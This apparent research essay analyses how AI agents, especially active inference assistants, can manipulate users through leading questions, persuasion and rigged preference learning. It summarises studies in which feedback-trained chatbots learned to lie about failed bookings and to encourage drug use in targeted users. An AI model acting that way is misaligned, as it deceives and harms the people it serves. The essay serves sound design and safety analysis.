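An agent can influence answers in three ways. It can phrase its questions to get the approving answers it prefers, choose wording that makes the answers easy to predict, or change what the person wants. These come from different parts of the agent's design, so preventing one may not prevent the others.

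### Asking for a "yes"

Suppose the file assistant gives "yes" a preferred probability of 0.9 and "no" a preferred probability of 0.1. It assigns a 30 percent probability to the user wanting the folder deleted. It expects a "yes" 34 percent of the time if it asks plainly whether to delete the folder, and 64 percent of the time if it offers to free up some space. The friendlier wording raises the pragmatic value by 0.659 nats, while the plain question provides 0.316 nats of information. The assistant will therefore choose the friendlier wording even if the reply reveals nothing about theta.

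Language models can learn by trial and error to influence people's answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots were not active inference agents, but the ratings had the same role as a preference for approval would have in one.

In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Although this question appears to be about the user's preferences, the chatbot had learned to ask it because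 it led to better ratings.

In another setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no clear change.

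The main model was small and the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting, though they find it plausible that a minority of users would respond this way. The chatbots changed within a few rounds even though they had been through safety training. A designer can't assume that an agent won't manipulate people just because its model contains nothing about manipulation.

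The designer can remove much of the incentive to influence the user's answer by making the file assistant indifferent between "yes" and "no". The approval rule in the previous section allows this because it penalizes only deleting a folder without approval. If the user refuses, the assistant can archive the folder without penalty. The incentive returns if the assistant also prefers empty folders, because it then needs a "yes" to get one.

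### Asking for a predictable answer

The researcher Jan Kulveit told Filan in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active inference system without built-in preferences would by default explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. Fixed prior preferences are the usual way to give it another aim.

One way to make a conversation predictable is to ask questions that supply their own answers. Suppose the assistant says "I'll archive these, all right?" and 95 percent of users agree, whatever they want. With a belief of 0.7 in "archive", this leading question compares with the open one as follows:

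| | "Archive or delete?" | "I'll archive these, all right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise at the answer (nats) | 0.641 | 0.199 |
| Ambiguity (nats) | 0.325 | 0.199 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.316 | 0 |

An agent that only minimised surprise, the drive Wen relies on, would ask the leading question. So would an agent that used the version of expected free energy with risk over hidden states and had flat preferences over those states. It would choose between the two questions only by their ambiguity, which is 0.127 nats lower for the leading one. An agent that scores information gain would ask the open question.

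Information gain therefore protects against leading questions only if the agent can recognise them. If the assistant models "all right?" like any other question, with answers that match theta nine times in ten, a "yes" raises its belief in archiving from 0.7 to 0.955, even though it has learned nothing from the user.

In some active inference accounts of communication, people seek agreement. In *A World unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) propose that evolution has given people a prior belief that their minds are like those of the people around them. In their account, people communicate to gather evidence for this belief, and communicating helps to make it true. Vasil et al. cite studies in which infants who point at something are dissatisfied until an adult shares their interest in it. Murray-Smith and colleagues similarly describe human-computer interaction as a negotiation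 in which each side acts to make what it observes match what it prefers.

An agent built to seek agreement could get it by learning what the user thinks or by persuading the user to adopt its own view. The theory doesn't favour learning over persuasion. This may not matter much between two people, since each can push back, but it matters more if one side is much better at persuasion.

### Changing what the person wants

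As long as theta is fixed, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect a question to push them in a chosen direction. For the open question above, the two possible beliefs average out to the current one:

0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70

The same is true of any other question. This protection disappears if the agent's actions can change theta, because the agent can then expect the user to want something different afterwards.

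The definition of epistemic value now makes a large difference. Let θ′ be the person's preferences after the agent has acted. Two quantities that seem to measure the same thing are:

Remaining uncertainty = E[ H( Q(θ′ | a, q) ) ]

Information gain = H( Q(θ′ | q) ) − E[ H( Q(θ′ | a, q) ) ]

An agent would minimise the first quantity or maximise the second. They differ by H( Q(θ′ | q) ), the uncertainty about θ′ that the agent predicts after it acts but before it receives the answer. If no action can change θ, this term is the same for every action, so a designer can drop it without changing which action the agent chooses.

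Suppose the file assistant has three options. It can ask an honest question. It can ask nothing and persuade the user until it assigns a probability of 0.99 to "archive". Or it can unsettle the user until both preferences are equally likely, and then ask.

| | Remaining uncertainty (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 0.295 | 0.316 |
| Persuade | 0.056 | 0 |
| Unsettle, then ask | 0.325 | 0.368 |

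An assistant that minimises its remaining uncertainty about the user's preferences persuades the user. One that maximises information gain has no reason to persuade, because it already predicts the result and would learn nothing from the user's answer. However, it gains the most information by making the user undecided before asking. Both behaviours follow from the definitions, but nobody has reported an active inference agent doing either.

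The pragmatic term also favours persuasion, since a user persuaded to want an archive will be pleased to get one. Suppose the assistant plans two moves ahead with the milder preferences used earlier, always sees the user's reaction to what it does with the folder, and gets a neutral reaction to talking. Without an epistemic term, persuading the user and then archiving scores 1.585, while asking and then acting on the answer scores 1.809. Lower scores are better, so the assistant persuades. Adding the usual epistemic term, information gain, changes the scores to 1.529 for persuasion and 1.198 for asking, so the assistant asks instead of trying to change what the user wants.

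This scoring also encourages the assistant to keep the user undecided. A question that makes the user less certain has a total score of 1.116, which is better than the honest question's score. The difference is small enough that a slight preference for not confusing people would remove it, but the designer would have to think of adding that preference.

### A counselling system that models its own influence

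PUMA, the system presented in *Know You Before You Speak*, is the closest real case. It conducts motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as smoking. PUMA keeps a belief about which of three stages of readiness to change the client is in. In precontemplation, the client denies or plays down the problem. In contemplation, they accept that there is one, and in preparation they have a concrete plan. PUMA also models how each kind of reply it can give moves the client between stages.

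Its score for a reply x is

G(x) = E[ H( Q(s′ | o′, x) ) ] − E[ ln P(o′ | C) ]

where s′ is the client's next state and o′ is what they say next. The first term is the remaining uncertainty. The derivation in *Know You Before You Speak* starts from information gain and then drops the predicted uncertainty H( Q(s′ | x) ), on the grounds that it "varies negligibly across candidate actions".

This is hard to reconcile with the system's purpose, which is to choose replies by how they will change the client. Suppose one reply would leave the client equally likely to be in contemplation or preparation, and another would make preparation 95 percent likely. The dropped term is 0.693 nats for the first reply and 0.199 for the second. Without it, the score rewards PUMA for making the client predictable as well as for learning about them.

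It isn't clear how much the formula affected PUMA's behaviour. The paper lists weights of 0.4 for the epistemic term and 0.6 for the pragmatic term, but the published prompt for choosing a reply contains no calculation. The prompt instructs a language model to consider what it still needs to learn about the patient and what would best move the patient towards change, then name one action. The results therefore can't show that the formula led to steering.

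The tests used simulated clients who all started in precontemplation. The main measure was how many reached preparation within 20 turns:

| | With Qwen3-8B | With Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 75.9% | 83.0% |
| Best rival system | 52.0% | 59.0% |

Removing the step that weighs learning against progress lowered the Qwen version's figure to 62.1 percent. The percentages would fit a test of 29 clients, so the difference would be four people. A language model rated the quality of PUMA's counselling 4.37 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.85 for replies by human counsellors. The researchers say the results are not direct evidence that PUMA would work in a clinic.

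This kind of steering is defensible when the client shares the goal. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking wants the counsellor to strengthen their resolve, and a counsellor who only recorded their current wishes would be little use. The methods that worked in the simulation were also fairly respectful. Clients moved forward when the counsellor addressed beliefs, motives and plans in their own profiles, while general remarks had little effect. In one example, a smoker was worried about a child's asthma inhaler. PUMA asked what information would help, explained that such inhalers are generally safe, and then discussed ways to reduce the child's exposure to smoke. The client then asked for help with quitting.

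A client in precontemplation has not yet accepted the goal. The test counted PUMA as successful when it brought the client to accept the goal, and didn't measure whether the client would have objected to the method or regretted the result. The same design would work equally well for a goal that only the operator wanted, because the operator sets P(o′ | C).

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

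*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes in general terms what can go wrong when an agent learns what to aim for while already acting. Its example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. A banker can earn a reward of 10 and a doctor a reward of 1.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose their own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change what it expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the answers only reveal a fact that was settled in advance, for example when the child knows that both parents agree but doesn't know which career they would name.

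In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't improve the odds of "banker" by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable, but the child's choice still determines the outcome whenever the parents disagree.

They tested this on a small grid, where the agent had to walk to a parent to ask and lost 0.1 for each step. Two of the results bear directly on the claim about asking:

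- When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money. It earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have had by going straight there. The question was pointless, but its learning rule counted only answers that it had actually received.
- When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as it didn't ask, its rule gave equal weight to both careers, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the standard of the correct career, it had earned −0.1.

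An agent that is formally unsure about its goal can therefore have a strong reason not to find out what it is. For example, a file assistant with the rule "the user's preference is whatever the user last clicked" can change the preference by changing the buttons. An active inference agent avoids this problem if it treats theta as a fixed fact and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because its learning process is then uninfluenceable.

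### Preferences that change

Treating preferences as facts settled in advance works less well for people, because what they want can change during a conversation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as something the AI's actions can alter.

One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one then counts as +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Bob does come to like what it shows him, so the system isn't mistaken about his preferences.

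The same problem arises in the active inference design where the agent prefers whatever the user prefers. If the agent's preferences change whenever theta changes, it can satisfy them by doing what the user wants or by getting the user to want what is easiest for the agent to do.

Da Costa and colleagues note the related problem that a benevolent agent might still deceive someone for that person's own good, as people do when they tell white lies.

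Their measure of harm is how improbable an experience is under the person's own model, which gives an agent a reason to lie. If a user is 99 percent sure that a folder is safe and then finds it gone, the measured harm is 4.6 nats. If the assistant first convinces them that a server fault has probably destroyed the folder, so that they are 90 percent sure it is gone, the measured harm is 0.1 nats, even though they have lost the same files.

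### How far AI can move people

The file example assumed that the assistant could persuade almost anyone. Real effects are smaller, although current systems can be very persuasive in a direct conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Elite debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

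The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so short messages also had a substantial effect. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

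Covert persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary purposes. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Votes on a specific proposal shifted by about 1 percentage point in the covert group, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points in the open group.

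One reason the effect was small is that 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never had a conversation with it that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small.

An assistant that asks a question doesn't have to wait for the topic to come up, so another experiment by Velez and colleagues may be a better guide. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. People may be easier or harder to influence on a personal decision than on a public issue.

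Even a neutral question about whether people intend to do something can change how likely they are to do it, which psychologists call the "question-behaviour effect". The basic income experiment can't show how large this effect is, because the researchers asked every group about the policy each week. An agent that ignores the effect will mistake a preference its question helped create for one that already existed.

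If an agent minimises remaining uncertainty, even a slight influence on the user can change which question it asks. Suppose a slanted question raises the chance that the user wants an archive from 0.70 to 0.71, and the user then answers as reliably as before. The remaining uncertainty is 0.292 nats, compared with 0.295 after an honest question. With a shift of 21 percentage points, it is 0.169. Any push towards what the assistant already expects lowers the remaining uncertainty, so the assistant will prefer the slanted question.

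### Learning what the person wanted beforehand

A designer can instead have the agent learn about θ₀, the person's preferences before the exchange began. The agent's actions can't change θ₀, so its initial uncertainty about θ₀ is the same for every option. Minimizing the expected remaining uncertainty and maximizing the expected information gain therefore lead to the same choice.

This makes honest questions the best option in the file example. An honest question still provides 0.316 nats of information about what the user originally wanted. If the assistant persuades the user first, the answer provides only about 0.001 nats. If it unsettles them first, the answer provides 0.152 nats, even if it changes no more minds than it needs to.

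Learning θ₀, the user's original preference, works only if the agent's model includes the effect of its own words. An agent that believes it can't influence people will read a persuaded user's answer as a report of their original preference. θ₀ is also not always the right preference to act on, even when it is sensible to learn about. The user who wanted files deleted because they wrongly believed the server had copies should be able to learn the truth and change their mind, but an assistant that acted on θ₀ would still delete the files.

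Carroll and colleagues show that a system that acts on people's initial preferences can serve them badly. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep him one. Such a system can also still have a reason to change people. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Regularly updating the initial preferences doesn't necessarily help, because someone whom the system has already changed may confirm their new preference.

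They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that people might reject or prevents the system from doing much. The most cautious allows an action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer it to no action. In Bob's case, it allows no action. In the file example, it would probably allow the assistant to warn the user that a deletion is permanent, but not to talk them out of it.

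### Plain wording and fixed rules

Neutral wording is a simpler precaution. A designer could write the questions for important decisions in advance, present the options in random order, and stop the assistant from adding arguments. This would deal with most leading questions and the offer to "free up some space". None of the experiments above tested neutral wording as a remedy.

Some influence remains because the agent still decides when to ask and which decisions to ask about. People also need information to answer well. For example, a user should know that deletion is permanent and whether another copy exists. But information is also what made AI so persuasive in the debates. It seems sensible for the designer to decide in advance which facts to present for each type of decision, so that the assistant can't select them to suit the answer it expects.

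Filtering out bad behaviour afterwards is less reliable. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using language models to remove harmful conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation, and the safety examples improved its scores on safety tests more than its behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues' more fundamental remedy is to base the goal on what would have happened without the agent's influence. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago can't affect its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever is written there in an hour can choose its goal by writing the reward itself. An agent told to maximise what would have been written if nobody had switched the agent on can't affect its goal either, because its own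 note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

For the file assistant, the target could be the answer the user would have given to a fixed, plainly worded question before the assistant said anything else. Persuasion wouldn't change that target. In the grid experiments, agents with a rule like this stopped asking pointless questions and stopped avoiding unwelcome answers.

Their success depended on the researchers' decision to define the correct career as the one the mother would recommend. A designer similarly has to decide which question, moment and person define the correct answer. The agent also has to estimate an answer that nobody gave, and a mistake in its model of the user would affect that estimate like any other.

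An agent that is supposed to accept correction faces a more serious difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it. A rule that nobody can influence protects the user from the assistant, but the user can't fix it if it turns out to be wrong. Most people would probably want to be able to fix the rule, and would then have to protect themselves by limiting what the assistant can say and do while they change it.
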